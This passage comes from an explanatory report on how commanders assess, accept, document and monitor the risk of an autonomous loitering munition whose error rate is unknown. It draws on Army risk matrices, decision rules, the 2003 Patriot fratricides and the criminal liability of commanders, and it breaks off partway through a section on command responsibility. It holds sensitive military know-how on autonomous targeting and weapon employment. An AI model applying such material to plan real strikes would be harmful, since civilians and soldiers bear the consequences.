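The matrix has four risk levels. A hazard that could kill someone is Extremely High if its probability is Frequent or Likely, High if it is Occasional or Seldom, and Medium if it is Unlikely. Engineers use similar words for probability under Military Standard 882E, but with different meanings. The Army calls a hazard Frequent if about 500 exposures without proper controls would produce a harmful event, and Likely if about 1,000 would. It gives no figures for the other three probabilities. A munition that attacks one civilian truck in 500 is therefore Frequent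 to the commander's staff, while the engineers would call it Occasional.

The risk levels don't match either. High is the worst rating on the engineers' scale but only the second worst on the commander's. A staff officer who copies "High" from the programme's paperwork onto the mission worksheet may lower the rating by a level without noticing.

### Where the steps need a probability

The staff need a probability in the second step, and again in the third, when they rate the hazard with its safeguards in place. The commander needs one too, because Army leaders should accept a risk only if the potential benefit outweighs the potential loss. The U.S. Army tells staffs to estimate probability from what they know about the hazard and from similar past events. A new munition has few of these, and the Army's matrix, like the engineers', has no level for "unknown". The guidance ranks experience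 and sound judgement above any set of codes, but it may be that nobody in the headquarters has seen this munition attack anything.

A cautious staff can use the highest probability that the tests haven't ruled out. After 300 clean passes over trucks, that probability is about 1%, which is higher than one in 500, so the hazard stays Frequent and the risk stays Extremely High. Testers would need about 3,000 clean passes to rule out Likely as well.

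The staff can also lower the rating without learning anything about the software, by keeping people away from the munition. If the box is empty and a drone crew is watching it, several things must go wrong at once before the munition kills a civilian. That is close to how the Army describes Seldom, so the risk falls to High. The lower rating is valid only while the troops carry out the safeguard, so the risk returns to Extremely High if the drone crew leaves early.

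The severity scale could lead a staff to underrate civilian deaths. Its worst category, Catastrophic, includes any death and "unacceptable collateral damage", but "significant collateral damage" is only Critical. A staff that counts a civilian truck driver's death as collateral damage could therefore rate it Critical, which would lower the risk level of a Seldom hazard from High to Medium. The staff should rate any civilian death as Catastrophic, just as they would a soldier's.

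One of the Army's principles is that commanders should accept no unnecessary risk, and they can apply it without knowing any probabilities. A risk is unnecessary if it does not contribute meaningfully to the mission or if it needlessly endangers lives. If a crewed aircraft can destroy the launcher just as well with little danger to its crew, the risk of using a munition that nobody understands is unnecessary, whatever the munition's error rate.

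The matrix also has critics inside the Army. Gervais and Brookshire (2023), two lieutenant colonels, one of them retired, describe an exercise in which a division's staff rated hazards such as enemy aircraft and chemical weapons, yet the division kept suffering losses the staff had not expected. They consider the matrix a tool for preventing accidents, useful for a soldier driving home for the holidays. In their view, a general with 25 years' service who uses it at the level of a division learns little more than that war is dangerous.

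They want staffs to try to avoid a risk, then eliminate it, then reduce it, and only then ask the general to accept what is left. Their charts show where and when the force will meet each risk and what decision it may require, and they list the risk to the mission separately from the risk to the force. These charts suit the munition well because its danger depends heavily on place and time, but its commander also needs a column for the risk to civilians.

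### Who may accept the risk

Under the Army's general guidance, each commander sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk he or she is willing to accept. Subordinates who cannot bring a plan within that tolerance must send the decision up the chain of command. A commander also needs approval from above to accept a risk that might cause the higher commander's mission to fail. The guidance does not tie each risk level to a rank.

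Local orders specify which rank can accept each level of risk. Under Cadet Command's *Risk Management Worksheet* (2001), a form from the command that trains future officers, a battalion commander could accept low risk and a brigade commander could accept moderate risk. The commanding general or a deputy could accept high risk, and nobody in the command could accept extremely high risk. A wartime headquarters may assign these levels to different ranks, so the munition's commander has to check the orders for that theatre.

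U.S. Army Europe's *Small Unit Risk Management* (2019) adds two considerations to the risk level. One is how long the risk will last. Units may not divide that time into shorter periods to keep the decision at a lower rank, so a task that takes one week every month for three years counts as three years. By the same reasoning, a plan to launch five munitions a day for a month should go to whoever can accept a month of risk.

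The other is who can control the hazard. Only a commander with the resources or authority to do so may accept the risk. For example, if the safeguard is the brigade's drone, a battalion commander who cannot keep it overhead should not accept the risk.

All these arrangements depend on the risk rating, so an optimistic guess at the probability can leave the decision at too low a level, as it can during the approvals before fielding. The Army's guidance lets senior commanders reserve the decision on certain missions for themselves even when the residual risk is low. A division commander could avoid this problem by reserving the decision on every launch of a weapon that has no error rate supported by evidence.

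### Three rules for an unknown probability

Suppose, with invented figures, that the staff believe the munition attacks the wrong thing in either 0.1% of engagements or, if it has a flaw nobody has found, 10%. They score all harm on a single scale, where each wrong attack counts as 20 points. The unit could use the munition in 20 engagements or in only five. Limiting it to five would let some launchers escape, and the lost military effect would count as 4 points. Not using the munition at all would count as 10.

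| Choice | Loss if the rate is 0.1% | Loss if the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 20 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.4 | 20 × 0.1 × 20 = 40 |
| Restricted use | 5 × 0.001 × 20 + 4 = 4.1 | 5 × 0.1 × 20 + 4 = 14 |
| Refusal | 10 | 10 |

Under the **worst-case rule**, the commander compares only the larger loss in each row and picks the option where it is smallest. Those losses are 40, 14 and 10, so the commander refuses. The commander doesn't have to guess which rate is true, and the rule protects people who would suffer from a wrong guess. But a single bad possibility decides the choice, however far-fetched it is. Someone can always imagine a worse flaw, and a commander who assumed that every weapon might fail every time would hardly use any.

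A commander can **minimise the greatest regret**. Regret is how much greater the loss from a choice is than the loss from the best choice at the same error rate. If the rate is 10%, for example, refusal is best, with a loss of 10. Full use has a loss of 40, so its regret is 30.

| Choice | Regret if the rate is 0.1% | Regret if the rate is 10% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 0 | 30 | 30 |
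| Restricted use | 3.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Refusal | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |

The commander restricts the weapon's use. This rule also requires no guess, and it takes into account the launchers that would survive a needless refusal. Its weakness is that regret depends on which options the staff include in the table. Including an unlawful attack can make a lawful choice look more regrettable than it is.

**Minimise expected loss under a stated guess.** The commander says how likely the bad rate is and works out the average loss. If q is the chance that the rate is 10%, the averages are:

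full use: 0.4 + 39.6q

restricted use: 4.1 + 9.9q

refusal: 10

Full use is best if q is below about 12%, restricted use from there up to about 60%, and refusal above that. At 30%, the losses are 12.3 for full use, 7.1 for restricted use and 10 for refusal. A staff that can defend only a range of 20% to 50% for q can still choose restricted use, because it is best across that whole range.

The danger is that the guess has no basis. People with no information often say 50%, as if that were neutral, but here saying 50% means claiming that the munition's average error rate is about 5%.

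The commander should choose the rule based on the evidence. If relevant trials support the guess, expected loss makes the best use of them. If nobody can defend any guess and the likely victims are civilians, the worst-case rule is the better choice, provided an engineer considers the worst case possible. The regret rule is a useful check on both, especially when a small first operation would be easy to stop.

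### What would change the answer

If the staff in this example knew the true error rate, full use would be best below about 1.3%, restricted use between 1.3% and 6%, and refusal above 6%. These two limits matter more than 0.1% and 10%. Under the expected-loss rule, the staff compare the average of the possible rates with the limits, and under the worst-case rule they compare the highest. They therefore need to know only which of the three ranges the true rate is in.

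The commander can use this to work out how much testing would help. After 49 error-free engagements in conditions like those of the mission, the upper bound drops below 6%. A commander who treats the bound as the worst case and follows the worst-case rule would then choose restricted use instead of refusal, and after 224 error-free engagements would choose full use. If range time is available this week and the launchers can wait, running 49 trials may be better than any of the three options in the table.

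The loss assigned to refusal matters just as much. Raising it from 10 to 15 changes the worst-case rule's result to restricted use, with no new evidence about the munition. A commander under pressure from the "risk of inaction" memos should therefore ask for the reasoning behind that figure too.

The comparison also favors restricted use by assuming that five attacks recover 6 of the 10 units that refusal would lose. This is reasonable if the attacks are saved for the most dangerous launchers. If all 20 targets were equally important, five attacks would recover only 2.5 units, and restricted use would never be the best option under the expected-loss rule. Full use would be best if the probability of the bad rate were below about 24%, and refusal would be best otherwise. Restricted use would still be best under the regret rule.

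The loss of 40 is an average, so it doesn't show a commander how bad a single day could be. At a 10% error rate, 20 independent engagements produce two wrong attacks on average. But if the errors come from a kind of dust that blows on one day in ten, the unit makes no wrong attacks on most days and 20 on a dusty one, for a loss of 400. With losses of 400 for full use and 104 for restricted use, a commander following either the worst-case rule or the regret rule would refuse the weapon.

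### What the arithmetic cannot settle

Legal limits come before any of these rules. If full use would be an indiscriminate attack, the staff should delete that row before they start, however small its expected loss. The law on excessive harm and feasible precautions also applies, even when the total looks favourable.

Measuring all losses in one unit hides a moral judgement. In the example, a wrong attack counts as twice as bad as cancelling the whole mission because somebody assigned them 20 and 10 units. If an officer counted a wrong attack as 5 units, the losses at the bad error rate would be 10, 6.5 and 10, and the worst-case rule would allow restricted use. The weight given to the victims can change the decision as easily as the munition's error rate can, and testing cannot determine the right weight.

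People disagree about whether such a scale is legitimate. Some think any decision to attack already weighs civilian lives against something else, and that writing down the weights at least lets others challenge them. Others object that killing a civilian wrongs that person, and that destroying a launcher cannot make up for it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether soldiers must accept extra danger to spare civilians. Michael Walzer has long argued that they must accept some. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state's duty to protect its own soldiers comes before its duty to foreign civilians in places it does not control. A commander who follows Walzer may have to send a patrol to look at the truck, while one who follows Kasher and Yadlin may send the munition instead.

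A commander cannot resolve that dispute before a launch but can make it visible. The staff could list wrong attacks, danger to troops and the effect on the mission in separate columns. For full use, they would report an average of either 0.02 or 2 wrong attacks, depending on the error rate, and no mission shortfall. For restricted use, they would report 0.005 or 0.5 and name the launchers likely to escape. The commander must then explain in words why the launchers are worth the danger, and a superior can disagree with the explanation.

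### Comparison with soldiers and existing weapons

A munition that makes mistakes may still be better than the alternative. CNA (2018) describes human errors in Afghanistan, where troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties during the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. CNA proposes that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons strike the wrong people. If the autonomous weapon does so less often, using it might even count as one of the feasible precautions that the law requires.

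This is the right comparison, but it needs two error rates, and the commander has neither. The 17% is a share of casualties. It doesn't measure how often troops fire at the wrong target, because it leaves out the times they fired at the right one. Suppose a study found that crews attack the wrong vehicle in 3% of engagements. To show with 95% confidence that the munition does better, testers would need 99 engagements without an error, in the same conditions. After 30 without an error, the upper bound on the munition's error rate is 9.5%, so it could still attack the wrong vehicle about three times as often as the crews.

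A weapon with a lower error rate can still make more wrong attacks if it is used more often. Ten attacks by crews with a 3% error rate lead to 0.3 wrong attacks on average, while 60 attacks by munitions with a 1% error rate lead to 0.6. Commanders may be tempted to attack more often when munitions are cheap, so the staff should compare the number of wrong attacks per launcher destroyed or over the whole operation.

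The standard set by human crews can also change. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan planned more carefully, for example by studying normal civilian life in an area before an operation. CNA found that this reduced civilian casualties without any apparent harm to the missions. A fair comparison therefore sets an autonomous weapon against a crew that takes such care, rather than against a hurried crew's worst mistakes.

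Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, would instead allow an autonomous weapon only if its users can validate at least about as much confidence in it as armed forces have in their soldiers. He points out that soldiers are in a sense autonomous weapons too, since nobody can be sure what they will do in combat. Armed forces send them anyway, because training and responsible command give good grounds for expecting them to obey the law.

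This test concerns confidence, so a munition of unknown reliability fails it even if it would outperform any soldier. A commander cannot act on a superiority that nobody has shown. Confidence can also come from the setting. Corn contrasts landmines with Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects warships from missiles. Neither can tell a civilian from an enemy, but at sea hardly anything except a real missile flies low and fast towards a warship. Likewise, the munition could pass the test over an empty desert but would fail it over the highway.

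### Whose risk the commander accepts

A commander has clear authority to accept risk for the soldiers under their command. Those soldiers joined a profession that expects them to face danger, and their leaders will answer to them and their families. An autonomous weapon can reduce that danger, and Corn expects this to be one of its main attractions for military leaders. But it may shift the danger to other people instead of removing it. Suppose a patrol sent to identify the launcher would lose an average of 0.2 soldiers, while the munition would endanger no soldiers and kill between 0 and 2 truck drivers. A worksheet that recorded only the risk to the force would show the benefit to the soldiers but omit the risk to the drivers.

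When a hazard exposes another organisation, such as an allied force, U.S. Army Europe requires that organisation's responsible authority to acknowledge the hazard and accept the risk to its own people and equipment. If an allied battalion runs supply trucks along the edge of the box, its commander should see the evidence on the munition, including the list of vehicles the munition was never tested against. If the commander refuses to accept the risk, the staff should move the box or stop the trucks for two hours. An allied government may also apply stricter legal rules than the United States does.

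Civilians on the enemy's side of the front have no such representative. Nobody can ask the truck drivers whether they accept the risk, and a warning might prompt the launcher crews to leave. The commander is therefore accepting a risk on behalf of people who would probably refuse it. This is a reason to demand better evidence than soldiers might accept for themselves, though an attack may still be justified if the launchers threaten civilians elsewhere.

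### The written record

For deliberate planning, the Army records risk decisions on a worksheet called DD Form 2977. It lists each hazard, the initial risk, the safeguards, who will carry them out and the residual risk. The approving officer then signs it. The form also has space for later reviews and comments, but no box for an unknown probability.

The unit should therefore attach a page that says what nobody knows. The one below uses invented details for the desert mission.

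| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restricted use: up to five launches inside the box on the map |
| Unknown | How often the munition attacks civilian vehicles in this area; whether dust or decoys cause errors |
| Evidence | 60 clean test flights in dry daylight, each past 5 trucks; no tests with cement trucks, jamming or decoys |
| Residual risk | High, because a civilian could enter unseen; the rating relies on the empty box, not on the software |
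| Worst case considered | All five attacks hit civilian vehicles, with up to four deaths in each |
| Safeguards | Area and time limits in the munition; drone watch on the box and 10 kilometres around it; abort link |
| Alternatives rejected | Crewed aircraft: none in range before noon. Waiting for more tests: launchers expected to fire today. Twenty launches: too much harm if the error rate is high |
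| Reason for accepting | The launchers threaten a base with 500 people, and the watch has seen no civilians since dawn |
| Others exposed | Allied supply battalion, whose commander agreed in writing to keep trucks out until 1100 |
| Accepted by | Division commander: name, signature and time |
| Expires | 14 March, 1100 |
| Cancelled if | A civilian enters the watched zone; the watch fails; rain, heavy dust, jamming or decoys appear; the software changes; any munition attacks something other than a launcher |

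The commander should record the rejected alternatives as carefully as the safeguards. They show whether the commander compared the munition with real options or only with doing nothing, and a superior who knows that an aircraft is free at 1000 can correct the omission before the launch. If there is no time to write, the commander can state the same points over a recorded radio channel, and the staff can fill in the page afterwards without changing the reasons.

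The person who decides to accept the risk should sign the page, not the staff officer who prepared it. An expiry date makes that person reconsider the decision only if renewal takes some thought. A unit that renews a two-hour acceptance every morning for a month has accepted a month of risk, and under the rule in U.S. Army Europe's pamphlet, someone more senior may have to make that decision. When one of the cancelling conditions occurs, the acceptance ends at once, and nobody may launch again until an authorised commander signs a new one.

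## Monitoring the weapon in use and deciding when to stop

The loitering munition's first flights over enemy territory are also its first trials among real traffic and against a real enemy. They can provide evidence that the test range could not, but only slowly and with large gaps.

A weapon may be used too few times in wartime to pin down its error rate. A unit that makes 20 attacks without an error has shown, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 14%. If those attacks took place over a month in which the enemy changed tactics every week, the unit has four sets of five attacks, and each set shows, at the same confidence, only that the error rate was below 45%.

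Errors can also go unseen. The munition destroys itself along with whatever it hits, often beyond radio range, and a burnt cement truck can look much like a burnt launcher from the air. If a unit notices only half of its wrong attacks, 20 attacks without a reported error give an upper bound of 28% on the error rate instead of 14%. Errors that kill civilians behind enemy lines are probably the easiest to miss. By contrast, when American Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft in 2003, people noticed quickly because the aircraft did not return.

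### What to record, and who needs it

Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires a monitoring regime to be in place before senior officials approve fielding. Its operational test office sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding, and the service that owns the weapon is responsible for monitoring it. The directive does not list the data to collect. For the munition, a useful record of each flight would contain the following.

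| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Time, place, weather, light and traffic | Shows whether conditions matched the tests |
| Software version, seeker and settings | Identifies other munitions that may share a fault |
| Every object the software scored, including those it passed over | Without these, nobody can calculate an error rate |
| The last image and score, transmitted before impact | The munition destroys its own memory |
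| What the operator saw and did, and when | Separates the weapon's errors from the operator's |
| Jamming, decoys and lost links | Gives early warning of new enemy tactics |
| What the munition hit, who checked, and how sure they are | Keeps "unknown" from counting as a success |

The unit should fill in the same record for a near miss, when only luck or a person's intervention prevented a wrong attack. Suppose the munition chooses a wrong target on 1% of flights and an operator stops nine in ten of those attacks. Over 20 flights, there is an 18% chance of at least one wrong choice but only a 2% chance of a wrong attack. A unit that records only attacks would therefore usually have a clean record and learn nothing about the software.

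Near misses can easily go unreported. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, a crewed ship, shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. According to Task & Purpose, the first official release mentioned the downed jet but not the near miss. The Register (2004) quotes someone who was at a Patriot post when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" A warning like that is valuable only if crews elsewhere hear about it.

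The record should go to several people, at different speeds:

- The unit's commander needs it at once, to stop further launches.
- Every unit with the same software, including allied units, needs a short warning within hours.
- The programme office and the testers need the raw data within a day or so, to look for the cause and correct the evidence statement.
- The officer who accepted the risk, and the officials who approved the weapon, need to know that their decision may no longer be sound.
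- Civilian-harm staff can compare the record with reports from hospitals, aid groups and journalists that the unit never sees.

The repository of failures and near misses that the Senate committee proposed could store all this, but units still need the warning sent to them directly. British inquiries into two friendly-fire cases from the 2003 Iraq war took 14 and 28 months, according to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*, so the first warning has to go out before anyone knows the cause. Once investigators know it, they should share their findings widely. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the admiral who oversaw the Gettysburg investigation recommended sending its report to dozens of Navy units and commands.

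### A rule for stopping

A commander needs to decide before the first launch how many errors will stop the operation. The table shows how likely errors are in 20 independent uses.

| True error rate | At least one error | Two or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 10% | 88% | 61% |

Suppose the commander accepted the mission on the understanding that the error rate was 1%, and the munition then makes one wrong attack in 20. A statistician using the usual 5% standard would not reject the 1% figure, because a munition that good would produce at least one error 18% of the time. Two or more errors would occur only 1.7% of the time, so a second error would count as proof. Waiting for statistical proof therefore means waiting for a second wrong attack. (If the promised rate was 0.1%, the first error is already strong evidence against it.)

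The commander can pause without proof, as long as there is good reason to think the decision to launch may have been wrong. Suppose the staff had thought there was a 10% chance that the munition's true error rate was 10%, and a 90% chance that it was 0.1%. One error in 20 uses raises the chance of the higher rate from 10% to about 60%. With the invented losses used earlier to compare full use, restricted use and refusal, that error changes the best choice from full use to refusal.

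Stopping at the first error would needlessly pause 18% of such operations even if the munition had an acceptable 1% error rate, and launchers might escape during the pause. This is usually acceptable for a weapon that searches for targets. But completely stopping a weapon that protects people may lose more lives than it saves, so the rule for such a weapon should name a fallback, such as having an operator approve every shot.

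A rule for the munition, with invented details, might read:

> **Stopping rule: loitering munition, software version 4.2**
>
> Stop launching, and abort every munition in the air, at the first credible report that one has attacked anything other than a launcher. Warn every unit that has this software within one hour. Do the same if you cannot establish what two munitions in a row hit. If an operator stops a wrong attack, continue only with an operator approving each target. Resume normal use when investigators have found the cause, a repair or new limit prevents it from recurring, and the division commander has signed a new risk acceptance. If they have not found the cause within 72 hours, use the munition only where there are no civilians. After a second wrong attack, withdraw it until the officials who approved it have reviewed the evidence.

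An enemy could exploit this rule by staging a film of a burning bus. That is a reason to keep good records, because the munition's last image may let the staff dismiss a false report within minutes.

The rule also assumes some time between one error and the next, which fast weapons may not allow. The Gettysburg fired at both jets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) treated the losses as one incident but did not identify the weapon used. No headquarters can suspend a weapon between two shots a few seconds apart. Where the threat allows it, designers should make such a weapon pause after each engagement until an operator releases it.

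### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system made a fatal error. The Army responded, but a second fatal error followed 11 days later. The Patriot's computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the Patriot units' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but had no role against aircraft.

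Late on March 22, Greenwich time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The battery's crew had followed their rules of engagement. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, lists eight contributing factors, including those rules. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery could have checked a second, simpler identification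 code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

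Central Command gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Someone who relied only on that explanation would repair transponders without changing the criteria, the rules or the training.

Some of the weaknesses were already known. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who led a study of the shootdowns, wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying objects, but that this information never reached the crews' training or procedures. The Defense Science Board added that the identification system had performed poorly in many exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

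After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave commanders a chance to check before it fired (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). A further warning came when an American jet fired on a Patriot radar that its pilot took for an enemy missile site. CBS News counted the next shootdown as the third known time in the war that a Patriot had failed to distinguish friend from enemy.

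That shootdown came on April 2, when two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile, which made everyone more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

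Hawley describes the order differently. The officer in charge at the battalion said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to CNA, an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jets as friendly, but the Patriot had not matched that report to its own track, and the operator had not examined the track before giving the order.

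The sources also disagree about what the radar detected. Central Command said crews mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, and the interceptor, finding no missile, homed in on the jet with its own seeker. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol suggests that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals. The analyst John Pike adds that the Army had never planned to operate so many of them side by side. If they are right, the second battery's report was weak confirmation, because the same interference could have produced false tracks at both.

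The standby order failed because it added a pause but left important causes of the first error in place. The crews still trusted the computer and still had authority to fire in self-defence. The order also created a new hazard, because telling a battery in automatic mode to get ready now amounted to telling it to fire. A rehearsal with the launchers disconnected might well have exposed this hazard within an hour. A safeguard that commanders add in a hurry changes how the weapon works, so it needs its own test.

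After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for each shot, which often takes too long to get when a ballistic missile is incoming. Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came. The order stopped the errors but also removed most of the protection the Patriots provided.

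Patriots had provided that protection by engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as certain successes and one as probable. The two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units, but with so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share runs from about 2% to 52%. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the two losses also amount to one per 20,500 flights. A test that measured only how often Patriots hit missiles would have produced an excellent score and no information about the danger to aircraft.

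After the shootdowns, the Army added checks on decisions to fire, put similar incidents into training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that an upgrade intended partly to improve identification entered operational testing in September 2016, more than 13 years after the deaths.

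### Changes that cancel earlier evidence

A change can make a munition's risks unknown again, even if the munition has never made an error. Directive 3000.09 provides for more testing after a change and, for weapons that needed the senior review, a new review.

| Change | Example | What the earlier evidence still supports | Response under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | New recognition model | Only parts of the weapon that the update did not affect | Test that critical safety features still work; new review if the algorithms differ substantially |
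| Target | Fuel trucks instead of launchers | Navigation and timers, but not recognition | More testing; new review if the targets fall outside the approval |
| Place | From open desert to a highway | Flights in matching conditions | More testing if confidence is no longer sufficient; new review if the setting falls outside the approval |
| Enemy tactics | Launchers disguised as cement trucks | Behaviour against undisguised launchers | More testing; new review if expected countermeasures differ substantially |

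The test office can also require testing of every new operating state, such as standby or ready, and of the whole weapon if the way it moves between states changes. Such testing would be relevant to the fault behind the second Patriot shootdown. But the rule covers changes to the system, so it might not apply to a change that commanders make by order alone, as they did in 2003.

The rule on new reviews has a similar gap, because it refers to modified versions and variants of an approved weapon. If the enemy starts disguising launchers and nobody alters the munition, a programme could argue that the munition needs more testing but no new review. Commanders must still use the weapon consistently with its approval, so the safer reading is that an approval based on undisguised launchers no longer covers the mission.

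The directive doesn't define a "substantial" difference either, so officials should attach a list of specific triggers to the approval, such as the first sighting of a disguised launcher or the first flight over a paved road. Intelligence officers and drone crews are the ones likely to notice these things, but they may never have seen the test report, so they need the list too.

### What a human supervisor can catch

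Monitoring during a flight usually depends on an operator, but the Patriot crews show that an operator may add little. In the Tornado's case, according to Scharre, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and the operator accepted the computer's mistake and approved the shot.

Hawley concluded that people are very poor at supervising highly automated weapons. They must watch a system that is nearly always right and step in quickly on the rare occasions it is wrong. The general who commissioned the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During long error-free periods, operators become less watchful and lose the practice they would need to take over. But Hawley doesn't want people to always approve every shot, because when many missiles arrive at once, operators who intervene too much can be overwhelmed, and the defence fails.

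Even an alert operator needs time to understand what is going wrong. Suppose an automatic gun engages a new target every 10 seconds, and its operator takes 40 seconds to realise that it is attacking the wrong targets and switch it off. The gun can make about four more wrong attacks in that time. A larger warning light would save a few seconds at most, while a slower rate of fire or a smaller supply of ammunition would limit the damage even if nobody noticed the light.

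A unit that counts its operators as a safeguard should measure how often they catch the weapon's wrong choices of target. It could insert false targets into the display during ordinary shifts, with the weapon disconnected and without warning the crew. To show with 95% confidence that operators catch more than nine in ten wrong choices, the unit needs them to catch 29 in a row. Announced drills would probably overstate how many they catch, because operators look harder for errors when they expect them.

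When the link drops, the unit can no longer supervise its weapons or enforce its stopping rule. If five munitions are out of contact when the first report of a wrong attack arrives, all five may repeat the error before anyone can recall them. For its first missions beyond radio range, a unit should therefore send one munition at a time and find out what each one hit before launching the next.

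## Who answers when an accepted risk causes harm

Suppose the desert mission goes wrong. A cement truck has stood under trees in the box since before the drone crew began its watch. At 1020 it drives off, and the loitering munition misidentifies it as a launcher and strikes it, killing the driver and two labourers. That morning the division commander had signed a page that accepted the risk and stated that the rate of attacks on civilian vehicles was unknown. In a worse case, the commander signs for a flight over the highway with 500 trucks, where the munition has not been tested and no drone crew has kept watch, and three people die in the same way.

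### What the commander knew and wanted

Whether either launch was a crime depends largely on the commander's state of mind.

| State of mind | What it would mean here | Where it can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The commander wanted civilians to die | All courts that try war crimes |
| Knowledge | The commander was practically certain that the munition would attack civilians | Most courts, including the International Criminal Court |
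| Recklessness | The commander knew of a serious and unjustified risk to civilians and took it | The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and some national courts |
| Negligence | The commander missed a risk that a careful officer would have seen | Lesser military offences, but not usually war crimes |

Even certainty that civilians will die does not make an attack criminal by itself, since incidental deaths can be lawful.

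Under the International Criminal Court's general rule, a person is liable for a result only if they intend it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2007 a pre-trial chamber in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, held that foreseeing a possible result and accepting it was enough. Another chamber rejected that view in 2009, and in 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga's case set the standard at "virtual certainty".

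By that standard, both commanders would probably avoid conviction. Even a 63% chance of a wrong attack over the highway is far from certain, and if nobody knows the rate, a prosecutor can hardly prove that the commander was certain of the outcome. A commander who never saw a test report is therefore safer from conviction than one who read a bad report and launched anyway, which gives commanders a bad incentive to avoid test reports.

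The Yugoslavia tribunal set a stricter standard, holding in Galić's case that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, though not merely negligently. The highway commander would have a weaker defence under that standard. The defence could argue that recklessness requires awareness of a serious risk, and that nobody had shown this risk to be serious. The prosecution could answer that the commander knew the risk might be anything up to near certainty and launched without trying to find out. The prosecution has the better argument if the commander could have asked for the test data or sent a drone to look. In the desert case, the commander checked for civilians and the launchers threatened 500 people, so the risk is hard to call unjustified.

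Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, supports the high bar. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she argues that nobody should be criminally liable for wartime acts unless someone acted wilfully. That leaves open whether "wilfully" includes recklessness, and the highway case depends on the answer.

The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, so an American commander would more likely face military justice, which also punishes lesser faults. Involuntary manslaughter charges can be based on culpable negligence, and dereliction of duty charges on simple negligence. Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*), which gives investigators a standard to apply. A commander who used the munition over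 a highway when officials had approved it only for open desert could be guilty of dereliction without having committed a war crime.

Prosecutions for mistaken strikes are rare. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, the Pentagon disciplined 16 personnel administratively and charged nobody with a crime. The general who led Central Command at the time said the term "war crimes" is usually reserved for intentional acts.

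Repeated use complicates the question of what a commander knew. Suppose a general orders 500 independent launches, each with a known 1% chance of a wrong attack. The chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The general is virtually certain that a wrong attack will happen, but not that any particular launch will cause it. Because a criminal court normally judges a particular attack, this knowledge probably would not support a murder charge. But the general cannot claim that the first wrong attack was unforeseeable.

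### Why command responsibility fits a machine badly

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

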